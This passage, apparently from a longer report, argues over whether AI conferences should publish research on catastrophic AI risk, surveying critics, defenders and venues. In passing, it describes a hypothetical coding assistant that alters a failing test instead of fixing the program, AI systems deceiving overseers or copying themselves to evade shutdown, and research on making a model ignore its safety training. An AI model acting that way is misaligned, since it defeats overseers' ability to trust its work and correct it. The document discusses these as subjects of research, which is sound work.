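Many of the arguments that led people to worry about AI are in blog posts and online essays. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses a 2021 essay by Alex Flint. Flint's premises are that highly capable AI is likely this century, that rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, that uncoordinated deployment for profit makes the danger worse, and that prudence demands precaution. *Epistemic Norms* finds the essay compelling but objects that Flint does not explain how researchers should justify and check claims about safety. It proposes eight principles for doing so, including transparency, deliberate attempts to refute claims, and audits of uncertainty.

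Anonymous reviewers could do some of this checking. A historian reading Flint's second premise might ask how many rapid shifts in power threatened no one's existence. If these arguments influence researchers and governments anyway, and review would expose weak premises, it is better for conferences to review them than to leave them as essays.

Sceptics would benefit as well, because a conference that accepts arguments for the risk would have to accept good rebuttals on the same terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that critics have made their case in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, and that hardly any scholarly work develops it rigorously. It names a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception.

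However, peer review could give a weak argument authority without improving it. Reviewers may lack the background for newer topics, and acceptance at NeurIPS did not settle whether the power-seeking theorem mattered to alignment. Turner himself came to doubt that it did. Peer review is also not the only way to sort good evidence from bad. As Bommasani notes, the international report on AI safety can cite sources that have not passed peer review, and its expert authors judge their quality.

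A more modest and realistic hope is that reviewers will make authors define their terms, answer the obvious objections and mark speculation as speculation, as Turner and Tadepalli did in their sequel. Journal reviewers can do this too, and Price thanks two anonymous referees from *Royal Society Open Science* for comments on his essay. But an AI conference is more likely than a general science journal to find a referee who can tell whether a claim about training is true.

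### A form for authors

Reviewers would find this easier if authors set out their reasoning in a standard way. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire for the purpose, the x-risk sheet, which the author of a safety paper fills in and attaches. It has 15 questions in three parts:

- **Long-term effect.** The author explains how the work should reduce existential risk, which dangers it affects directly, which it affects indirectly (by improving a company's safety culture, say), and in what future scenario it could prevent sudden deaths on a large scale. The author then ticks a box for each weakness that applies: the result is fragile, no practical system could ever far outperform people at the task, the method relies on human reliability, or it costs too much in performance or profit.
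- **Safety and capability.** The author explains how the work improves safety more than it improves AI's general abilities, and names one way in which it might bring danger closer. Four more boxes cover signs that the work mainly makes AI more capable.
- **Other matters.** The author adds any doubts or clarifications.

The second part is there because a method that makes a system safer may also make it more capable, and greater capability can help or harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure both. For example, someone who makes a system better at detecting unusual images should also report whether it has become better at recognising ordinary ones. If the safety gain came entirely from better general recognition, the field would probably have made it anyway.

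Their completed examples show how an ordinary paper can connect to catastrophe. One covers adversarial training, which makes an image classifier robust by attacking it during training. In the sheet, they argue that a powerful AI system pursuing a flawed objective would search out every flaw, as an attacker would, so methods for resisting attack might one day help protect the objective. They admit that the kind of image distortion in the paper may be irrelevant to this, and they tick the box for competitive pressure because the method reduces accuracy.

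The form is only a starting point when someone who likes the paper fills it in, and a reviewer would have to challenge the answers. When Hendrycks and Mazeika filled it in for Turner and colleagues' theorem, they left the box for fragile results empty, although the box covers strong theoretical assumptions and the theorem assumes agents that act perfectly. They also wrote "N/A" when asked how the work might hasten danger.

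Hendrycks and Mazeika offered the sheet as a tool for safety researchers and did not ask conferences to require it. Requiring it for every paper would be a poor rule, because the first question is how the work is "intended to reduce existential risks", and a researcher working on faster image compression would have to leave the answer blank or make something up.

### Hopeful and fearful speculation

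In December 2025 Rich Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave an invited talk at NeurIPS, *The Oak Architecture*, in which he presented a "Vision of SuperIntelligence from Experience". According to the abstract, part of this vision of how superintelligence can arise is a design for an agent that never stops learning, sets itself subtasks, builds models of how to carry them out and plans with those models.

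Nobody has built a superintelligence, so claims about how one could arise and claims that one would be dangerous are both speculative. A conference that gives the first kind of claim an hour in its largest programme slot cannot consistently reject the second kind just for being speculative.

Russell made a similar complaint about the whole field. In 2016 the One Hundred Year Study, which Horvitz had founded, published a report stating that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that researchers were denying that their own goal was achievable because they saw talk of risk as an attack on AI.

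The comparison with Sutton's talk is inexact, because no reviewer had to accept the talk and because Sutton described components that other researchers can build and measure, whereas a forecast of extinction may include none. But work on catastrophic risk can be concrete too. The off-switch game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is at least as precise as Sutton's design.

Consistency requires reviewers to apply a single standard to speculative claims. A reviewer who lets one author write that a new method is a step towards general intelligence should let another write that a new method is a step towards keeping a generally intelligent system under control. A conference could also meet this standard by refusing both kinds of speculation for lack of evidence, so the argument does not guarantee catastrophic-risk papers a place.

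## The case against giving it a place

Some critics would like conferences to refuse all speculation about superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful. Others object that the subject takes attention from people AI already harms, or that it serves the companies building the technology. Most of these critics were arguing with newspapers, governments or the field at large, and few were writing about what NeurIPS or ICML should accept. Their arguments, like the supporters', therefore need some adapting before they apply to a particular paper.

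### Claims that reviewers cannot check

Researchers trust conference papers because other people can check the results by rerunning an experiment or working through a proof. Nobody can observe a takeover by a machine that does not exist. If ICML publishes a paper about such a takeover, a journalist or a minister may read "published at ICML" to mean that experts have confirmed the danger, even though the reviewers had no way to confirm it.

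Critics differ in how strongly they doubt that AI poses an existential risk. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker dismissing the risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the newspaper *El País* that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative".

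*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, makes the more specific complaint that forecasts of existential risk from AI, unlike forecasts of other serious risks, cannot draw on empirical evidence. It supports this by quoting Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the danger. He wrote that nobody can look up actuarial statistics for an AI catastrophe, as they can for asteroid strikes, or rule one out with a precisely confirmed model, as physicists can for some of the disasters people have feared from their experiments.

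Häggström, a mathematician who thinks the risk is real, sets out the basic case for it in three premises that make the difficulty easy to see. The first is that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than a person at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. The second is that people could build it in the not-too-distant future. The third is that, unless they take care over its goals, the machine may come to put very different goals ahead of human welfare.

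Suppose a reader can say only that each premise, given the ones before it, has a probability between 10% and 90%. The probability that all three hold is then between 0.1% and 73%, a range too wide for a reviewer to call a finding. Even if all three hold, the machine would still have to defeat humanity for the catastrophe to occur. Häggström himself says that the theory behind the third premise is not "written in stone the way a mathematical theorem is", although he thinks it has stood up well to criticism.

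ICML has published a related argument about vague concepts. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a research goal. The term usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of task, but they decline to define it because researchers disagree so much about its meaning. One of the six "traps" they describe is that a vague goal makes bad science worse. Researchers who do not say what they mean by AGI cannot say what would refute a claim about it. They then choose convenient tests that may not measure AGI, and can read the same result as support for many different claims. One example is a paper that took a model's ability to link specific objects with a more general visual context as evidence of "imagination".

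Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were writing about AGI as a goal, but a paper on catastrophe can have the same problem. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out and would turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that a superintelligence would anticipate this and copy itself elsewhere. The reply rests mostly on defining a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people at virtually everything. A defender can answer any safeguard a critic suggests by saying that such a mind would get round it, and no observation of an existing system could prove the defender wrong.

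This is a good reason to reject a main-track paper that claims to show catastrophe is likely, but a poor reason to reject one that makes a smaller claim. "The Off-Switch Game," for example, shows what a robot with certain beliefs would do, and a reader can check the algebra without deciding whether anyone will build such a robot.

ICML publishes position papers for their arguments rather than their results, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues used that track. Nobody can replicate their claim that talk of AGI makes bad science worse, but researchers can still usefully argue about it. A critic who accepts their paper as a position paper needs some reason beyond the lack of replicable results to reject one on gradual disempowerment.

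As a warning from the field's history, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also say that AI researchers neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that turned out to be misguided, including gatekeeping against unpopular research agendas. They want the field to pursue several specific goals, with more disciplines involved in choosing them. A reviewer who took their advice would ask a catastrophic-risk paper's author for definitions and a statement of what would count against the thesis, and would reject the paper if the author had none.

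The worry about borrowed authority is harder to answer. A researcher who sees "Position" at the start of a title knows how to read the paper, but a journalist may leave the word out. Even if conferences label the paper clearly, they can't control how outsiders cite it.

### Attention taken from present harms

The displacement argument is that attention to future catastrophe takes attention, money or prestige from work on present harms. It reached a large audience on 2 December 2025, when the Princeton sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave an invited talk at NeurIPS. Princeton's AI and Society Lab put the crowd at nearly 10,000 in *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025).

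In the NeurIPS abstract for her talk, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, Tufekci observes that pessimists and optimists both treat the arrival of AGI or superintelligence as the decisive moment. She thinks this misunderstands the technology, because generative AI works differently from human intelligence. In her view, it is not a dim person gradually getting cleverer, just as a car was not a carriage without a horse.

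Tufekci argues that new technologies have revolutionary effects by making difficult things easy and scarce things common. This is destabilising because societies use difficulty as proof. A careful letter of application, for instance, used to show that the applicant had made an effort. Existing AI is already good enough to destroy many such proofs of effort, accuracy, sincerity and even humanity. Tufekci calls it "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" and says it could cause chaos long before AGI arrives, or even if AGI never does.

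Scale matters as much as ability in this account. *Executive Summary for AI and Society Lab at Princeton* gives the example of early motorists, who judged cars by their speed and welcomed the reduction in horse manure. Ten thousand cars carried their few owners faster, but ten million sit in traffic, and hundreds of millions have changed the climate and caused wars over resources. Even thorough testing of a single car in 1900 would have revealed little about these effects.

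Tufekci compares AI to the printing press. She says the religious wars that followed the press killed proportionally more people than all major wars and pandemics since. That cannot be right for the whole world, because the Second World War alone killed about 3% of the world's population, a larger share than usual estimates give for the Thirty Years' War. Her claim may be closer to the truth for parts of Germany. Either way, her example is a technology that led to mass death without superintelligence, so she is recommending that researchers study a different catastrophe, and a conference that took her advice would still publish papers on worldwide disaster. Her lab also grants that many of the risks of powerful AI "deserve attention", though it considers chatbots that companies design to keep people talking, and sell to advertisers, more urgent.

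The journalist Alex Reisner reported on the same conference for *The Atlantic*. Landymore recounts Reisner's criticism of Bengio in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*. Bengio worried that AI systems might one day deceive their creators and that powerful people might use them to sway public opinion. He put the catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away. Reisner complained that Bengio said nothing of the fake videos already affecting public debate and did not seriously address the harm chatbots were doing to some users' mental health. When a member of Tufekci's audience objected that people already knew about dangers such as chatbot addiction, Tufekci answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction."

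These are two observers' impressions of a meeting with thousands of papers, and they don't quite agree. Reisner also wrote that many AI developers were thinking about tangible problems, but that imagined ones dominated public conversation, including among the most prominent developers. If he is right, the distortion is greater in public talks and newspapers than in the proceedings.

The journal *Nature* made the argument about public debate in a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments* summarizes the editorial as claiming that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, and that this race brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The editorial also complained that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk.

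Jecker and colleagues suggest that extinction might get more attention than it deserves because it makes headlines and people repeat it. They retell a Buddhist story in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare decides that the earth is ending, and its panic sets off a stampede of larger animals. They also think fear of AI can draw attention away from other possible threats to human survival, such as drug-resistant microbes.

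Critics also object on philosophical grounds to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Because future people could vastly outnumber the living, a longtermist can find reasons to put almost any distant danger ahead of present suffering. Jecker and colleagues note that William MacAskill, one of longtermism's leading defenders, concedes that it favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. This objection has force against supporters who rely on unborn generations, but not against a case that counts only the eight billion people now alive. Jecker and colleagues end by asking for existential risk to be taken seriously alongside other concerns, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it out of conferences.

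### A complaint from within AI safety

AI conferences have themselves published versions of the displacement argument. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that safety researchers concentrate on misuse and existential risk and neglect AI's effects on people's jobs. They suggest that the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of agency and economic dignity at work.

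They cite a study by Demirci and colleagues, which found that online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, and posts for creating images fell by 17% after image generators appeared. They fear that the gains will go to the owners of AI companies, while lower-skilled workers lose their jobs and students who rely on chatbots learn less. They want support for displaced workers and a licensing system under which AI companies would pay the people whose work they train on.

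ICML chose this paper as one of 12 for talks in its 2025 position track. dblp's index of the track, *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), lists Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' paper and the one on gradual disempowerment as ordinary posters. At least in that year and track, including a catastrophic-risk paper did not keep its critics off the programme, and one of the critics' papers got the more prominent place.

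Hazra and colleagues also cite the gradual disempowerment paper to support their argument. They write that if AI replaces human workers, people could lose some of their influence as voters and consumers, and some of the indirect influence that comes from taking part in society. The paper on extinction and the paper on jobs therefore describe the same mechanism, and research on how fast institutions stop depending on human labour would be useful for both.

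### Whether attention is a fixed quantity

The displacement argument assumes that more attention for one subject means less for another. Häggström, who says his own sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, points out that this need not be so. Safety and ethics both belong to a larger field, the study of AI's effects on society, and publicity for one may help the whole field grow.

Suppose the larger field has 100 units of money, of which ethics gets 80 and safety 20. If the total is fixed and safety doubles its share, ethics falls to 60. But if alarm about extinction raises the total to 150 and safety gets 60 of that, ethics gets 90, which is 10 more than before even though its share has dropped from 80% to 60%. People working on ethics could then correctly observe that safety had become far more prominent and still be mistaken in thinking that this had reduced their funding.

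Häggström describes two early studies that found no crowding out. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics after public alarm about extinction rose in the spring of 2023, and the field appeared to gain over the rest of that year. In an experiment, Friedrich found that people who first read or heard about safety concerns gave more support to tackling ethical problems. Häggström does not consider either result conclusive. Both concern public attention, and reviewers and doctoral students may respond differently.

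*Examining Popular Arguments* tests the displacement argument premise by premise. One of its co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the article is not neutral, but its reasoning is clear. In its version of the argument, talk about existential risk has four supposed effects that distract people from present harms. The article examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

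| Supposed effect | The article's answer |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry |
| Executives dominate debates on policy | They are prominent, but executives in other industries have been too, and academics and politicians also signed the 2023 statement on extinction |
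| Companies steer debate towards the future | Little evidence; Google's chief executive told employees that biased results from the company's image generator were "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline |
| Politicians legislate for the future | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The article adds that even if all four effects were real, present harms would get less attention only if the total amount of attention were limited. It acknowledges some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

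The test shows that critics have not established their case, but it does not show that they are wrong. Its evidence is mostly individual examples, and a few California bills can't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The argument's first premise is much weaker for conference papers. An ICML poster on shutdown does not obviously attract investors, put executives in front of a parliament or change a bill. But the assumption that attention is limited becomes more plausible, because some research resources are fixed. An area chair has limited hours, a doctoral student writes one thesis, and NeurIPS has only a few invited talks.

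Places in the main track are less scarce than keynotes, since NeurIPS had room for more papers than it accepted in 2025. The displacement argument is therefore stronger against a keynote on extinction than against a sound paper on it. Even with keynotes, organisers have given large audiences to people who doubt the more dramatic forecasts. Tufekci spoke at NeurIPS in 2025, and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the essay "AI as Normal Technology", spoke at ICML in 2026. In the text of his talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He still thinks people should take seriously the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves, which could end the period in which his framework applies.

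### Whether ordinary precautions would be enough

*Examining Popular Arguments* also tests two arguments that scenarios of AI takeover need little special study.

One argument is that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed, malice or, in the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's phrase, "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Society already has good reasons to guard against these failings. On this view, doing so properly would also deal with any existential risk, and research on superintelligence would add little.

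The article argues that human failings may not always be to blame. Several groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. Someone who always blames human failings could call that a failing too, but then the claim becomes trivial, since any technological accident can be traced back to a human decision. The article adds that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

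The argument is about priority rather than merit, but reviewers can use part of it. An author who proposes a new defence against AI takeover should explain why ordinary testing, restrictions on access or better management would not be enough. If the author can't, a reviewer could point out that weakness whatever they think about extinction risk.

The other argument is that people will have many chances to stop before a disaster. Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* that an AI would depend on people for chips and energy until the whole economy ran without people.

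*Examining Popular Arguments* presents the chances to prevent a catastrophe before anyone builds a superintelligence as more promising than those afterwards. But people could use the earlier chances only if they recognised that a system was about to become dangerous and agreed to stop. New abilities have sometimes appeared in AI models without warning. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and none did.

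This second argument supports including the topic at conferences. If safety depends on noticing in time that a system is dangerous, someone has to develop ways to measure the danger, and researchers publish measurements of AI systems at these conferences. Pinker's advice is also hard to apply to gradual disempowerment, where there may be no single machine to refuse to build. The article does not examine this case closely because it uses "existential risk" to mean extinction.

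### Whose interests the subject serves

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the intellectual history of the race to build AGI. DAIR introduces the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* by asking how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates people to build it.

Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings, for instance by greatly extending their lives. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and some have concluded that preventing extinction is the best way to do it. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members and ideas, and that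 their values descend from Anglo-American eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist.

Gebru and Torres argue that the people who promise utopia through AGI and many of those who warn of extinction share the same vision of the future. They say talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for what their products do now. They would rather researchers built systems for defined tasks, which engineers know how to test.

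The history is relevant to the conferences because these circles fund some catastrophic-risk research. Jecker and colleagues link Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute to effective altruism and longtermism, and both organisations helped fund the work on the off-switch game. Funders can make a subject look more popular among researchers than it is, as the prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop may have done.

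But the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. The mathematics of the off-switch game holds regardless of who funded it. Concern about machines escaping control also has other sources, including Turing's radio talk, which predates effective altruism. Globaia, which published a simplified guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, cautions that not everyone associated with these movements holds every view in the bundle, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to the movements. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, goes further and questions whether the label is informative at all. It is of very little use to a reviewer, since knowing that an author is an effective altruist does not help in finding a mistake in the paper.

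A simpler complaint is that warnings of catastrophe make the companies that sell AI look impressive. Saying that a product might overpower humanity implies that it is extraordinarily capable, and investors may notice the capability more than the danger. Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers, and has called the warnings a diversion by people who are heavily invested in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies also use the subject to present themselves as concerned with safety, which reduces the pressure on them to address the harm they already do.

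Jecker and colleagues treat this as a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest such as profit tends to bias someone's judgement about a primary one. They are right that a company should not be the main source of advice about its own product. But their evidence concerns more than extinction risk. They cite Stanford's AI Index, which reported that writing on AI ethics in general was shifting from academic authors to industry-affiliated ones. If industry involvement were enough to disqualify a subject, it would also disqualify the study of present harms.

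*Examining Popular Arguments* replies that companies in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have typically played down the risks of their products. A company that told everyone its product might kill them would be inviting regulation. This is a fair point, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. A company might well prefer rules for systems that don't exist yet to rules for the ones it is selling, and it can use the danger to impress investors while telling regulators it has the danger under control. Companies have reasons both to exaggerate the risks and to play them down, and the balance probably differs from one company to another.

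An employee of an AI company might submit an experiment in which the company's own model appears to lie to its users. Whether the employer welcomes or dreads the attention, readers need someone outside the company to ask whether "lie" is the right word. According to Landymore, Reisner made this kind of complaint about reports in which Anthropic and OpenAI described chatbots as "unfaithful" and "dishonest". The companies could publish those reports without outside review. If conferences rejected such work because of who benefits from it, they would remove a check on claims that the companies would publish anyway.

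ICML reviewers could not apply the objection consistently, because authors submit anonymously and reviewers are not supposed to know who employs them. The organisers, however, do know who their sponsors and invited speakers are. They could reasonably decline to give a main-stage talk to an executive whose company is about to raise money, and still accept a paper on the same subject from one of its engineers.

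## The case for limited admission or separate venues

Many researchers take a position between treating catastrophic-risk papers like those on any other subject and turning them away. Some accept the research but would not give it priority. Others would publish the technical results without discussing extinction, or send the subject to specialist meetings. Even some people who worry about extinction would rather publish outside conferences.

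### Research without priority

In May 2023 prominent AI researchers signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published that July in the magazine *Noema*, objected to the words "global priority". The essay is by Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of the Montreal institute Mila, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, but write that research on it should not stop.

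They argue that humanity would pass several checkpoints on the way to such a catastrophe and could intervene at each one. When one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. An AI could not safely compete with people for resources until the economy could run without them. It could not kill people directly unless it controlled weapons of mass destruction, and governments can refuse to build weapons that an AI could control. It could damage the climate only through data centres and power stations that people build for it.

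A superintelligence might talk people into doing these things. Richards and colleagues would prepare for that by tackling the AI-assisted scams and manipulation that already exist, much as companies train staff to recognise phishing emails. This is the weakest part of their argument, because somebody usually still clicks on a bad link even after training reduces the number who do, and an AI trying to get a weapon might need to persuade only one person.

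They argue that existential risk should not get priority because attention is limited, which is also the premise of the displacement argument. An asteroid could also wipe out humanity, but people spend little on preventing it because more likely problems need the money. They also suggest that researchers who had to answer questionnaires about existential risk might pay less attention to whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. This is another reason not to make Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet compulsory.

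*Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* (2023) reports on conversations with the three Mila researchers that September. Richards said it was "great if someone is working on it, and if there are conferences about it", and he did not mind funding bodies devoted to the subject either. He objected to making it something that all researchers have to think about and that shapes most regulation. He would have supported the May statement if it had said only that researchers need to consider extinction from AI. He was talking about dedicated conferences, not NeurIPS, but someone who welcomes a conference on a topic can hardly call a sound paper on it unfit for a general conference.

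Richards also compared AI risk to climate science in the 1970s, when the data were not yet clear. He would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to resemble what climate scientists had by about 2000. Climate scientists had that evidence only because they had spent the intervening decades collecting it, so the comparison supports more early research on AI risk than he may have intended.

The philosopher Seth Lazar ranks the risks similarly but for a different reason. In an abstract for the *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, held by his MINT Lab at the Australian National University, he separates the risks of existing systems and their gradual improvements from risks that depend on a major scientific breakthrough. He would put existing systems first because people have to understand a technology before they can make it safer at a reasonable cost. By this standard, an experiment on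 how a current model could help someone make a biological weapon might deserve high priority, even though it concerns a catastrophic risk.

A conference would find it hard to apply either ranking in its main track. Suppose 60 sound papers on loss of control arrive in one year. Each reviewer sees only a few papers and can't tell whether the subject is getting too much space. The program chairs can, but if they rejected 30 of the papers to limit the subject's share of the program, they would be turning away work that met ICML's published standard. Organisers can limit a subject much more easily when they choose workshops and speakers.

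### Leaving out the catastrophe

Richards and colleagues also want research on AI systems that manipulate people when no engineer intended them to. They write that "we don't need to invoke the specter of human extinction" to motivate such work. Researchers motivated much of the early technical work on shutdown in the same way, without invoking extinction.

Researchers might find that a coding assistant, when its program fails a test, sometimes changes the test instead of fixing the program. In their paper's introduction, they could warn either that companies will ship broken software or that systems which learn to deceive their overseers could one day escape human control. The experiments would be identical, but a reviewer who finds talk of AI takeover absurd would have less to object to in the version about software, and a journalist couldn't quote that version as a prediction of extinction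 from a leading conference.

But that version leaves out useful information. The researchers may have chosen a simple, artificial test because they were thinking about future systems, and a reader who does not know this may wonder why they did not use real software. The paper also does not explain why the result should hold for a more capable system, which might recognise the test. A government adviser searching the proceedings for work on loss of control would probably miss the paper.

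Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat the step from present to future systems as a separate premise. Two papers can report similar experiments while only one presents them as a contribution to the safety of future systems. The quality of the experiments doesn't depend on whether that premise is true. But if the field counts a paper as safety research only when it states the premise, it will favour people who already believe in catastrophic risk over others who did the same work.

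This is one reason they prefer their own broad definition of the field, the Safety Conception, to the narrower one they call the Catastrophic Conception. They think a definition should explain why typical safety projects belong together, and that using it should help to reduce harm.

On the first point, they observe that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and is not closely tied to catastrophe. Language models can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of their training text. A definition that assigned the two problems to different fields would hide their common cause.

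On the second, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a research community that ranks all projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent with one that considers only catastrophic harms from future systems. They conclude that the first would prevent more harm because the second would pass over useful projects. This is true almost by definition, since the best choice from a full list cannot be worse than the best choice from part of it. But the comparison assumes that researchers can weigh a reduction in biased lending against a slightly smaller chance of extinction, which the two sides dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would keep its priority if it turned out to deserve it, though they suspect it would not.

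Under their definition, a conference still has no reason to remove discussion of catastrophe from its papers. They also reject an Engineering Conception, which would count only work that uses safety engineering methods, because it would exclude theoretical arguments about power-seeking and attempts to estimate the risk. For the coding paper, a reasonable compromise would be a short paragraph on the larger worry and what would have to be true for the result to apply to more capable systems.

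### Dedicated conferences

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social harms to appear alongside research on catastrophic harms, in new venues if existing ones can't accommodate both. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) now runs a conference that covers both. It first met on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, shortly before an international summit on AI. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, attendance was free but by invitation only, and applicants submitted a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster.

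The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026, again in Paris, according to *IASEAI2026 conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI* by DFKI, a German AI research centre that organised a workshop there. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*, an admiring article, put attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, about a twentieth of in-person attendance at NeurIPS in 2024. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel that included talks on human rights and trends in AI governance, so the programme was not only about catastrophe.

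AAAI Press processes the accepted papers from the second IASEAI conference and registers a permanent identifier for each, which makes them easier to cite than most workshop papers. Some of the events around the conference have much lighter submission requirements. One IASEAI workshop, AIMII, required only an anonymous abstract of at most 300 words, which is enough for a reviewer to tell whether an idea is interesting but not whether a proof is valid.

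Two other conferences suit some catastrophic-risk papers, although neither specialises in them. AAAI and the ACM have run a conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) since 2018, and its reviewers are used to arguments about law, institutions and values. The IEEE started its Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in 2023 for technical work on subjects such as attacks, defences and privacy. The paper on gradual disempowerment would fit AIES better, while a paper presenting a new way to make a model ignore its safety training would fit SaTML.

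The main advantage of a specialist conference is its reviewers. Suppose one in 20 reviewers at a general conference knows enough about loss of control to judge a paper on it. If the conference picked four reviewers at random, the chance that at least one of them knew enough would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. At a specialist conference where half the reviewers knew enough, the chance would be about 94%. General conferences do better than random because reviewers mark the papers they would like to read, but an unusual paper may still go to four people who know little about its subject.

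Specialists can share a mistake, however. If all four reviewers of a paper assume that a capable system will resist shutdown, none is likely to ask for evidence. A separate conference also keeps the work away from many people who train AI systems and might use or refute it.

Specialists don't always agree, though. At its one-day workshop, MINT Lab gave three philosophers 90 minutes each, which few speakers at ICML get. Lazar argued for putting the risks of existing systems first. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reviewed recent challenges to the argument that advanced AI would seek power, and concluded that there was still cause for serious concern. David Thorstad argued that the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving machines would quickly become far more intelligent than people, relies on poorly supported assumptions about growth. But all three were philosophers, and someone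 who trains AI models for a living might have raised different objections.

A workshop attached to NeurIPS or ICML reduces the isolation of a separate venue, because people attending the main conference can walk in. If the workshop publishes no proceedings, authors can usually submit a fuller version of their paper to the main track later.

### Publishing outside conferences

Some people who are very worried about AI publish on the websites of companies and research groups, or on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers discuss their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the Alignment Forum's explanation of why it exists, which begins with the idea that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. People who believe this have a reason to publish without waiting for peer review.

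Researchers who submitted papers to ICML in 2026 waited three months for a decision, and those rejected then had to wait for another conference's deadline. A researcher can publish a forum post the day they finish it and get the first criticism within hours. Posts can also be as long as the argument needs. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced the alignment problem in a series of posts that would not have fitted into ICML's eight pages. Posts are also easier to correct than papers in conference proceedings. When Turner decided that his power-seeking result was irrelevant to alignment, he added a note to his original post.

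Speed is a weak reason to avoid conferences, because authors can usually post a paper online during review. The complaint that conferences are too narrow was stronger before ICML added a track for position papers in 2024. It still has some force for long arguments, and for half-formed ideas that need discussion more than a decision to accept or reject them.

Forums have their own ways of excluding people. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. These create a risk that everyone comes to think alike. The paper also cites a critic named Williams, who warned in 2025 that conformity of style and deference to high-status members could stifle unconventional ideas. People often make the same complaint about peer review.

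Williams would redesign the whole system of producing knowledge and involve far more people in it. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, who wrote *Epistemic Norms*, wants to work through existing journals, conferences and funders, and to turn the informal habit of sharing ideas on forums into a duty to publish evidence that outsiders can check. This matters most for reports that companies post on their own websites, because outsiders can criticise such a report, but only a conference or journal can refuse to publish it until the company has run another test.

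### A code of norms and one imagined paper

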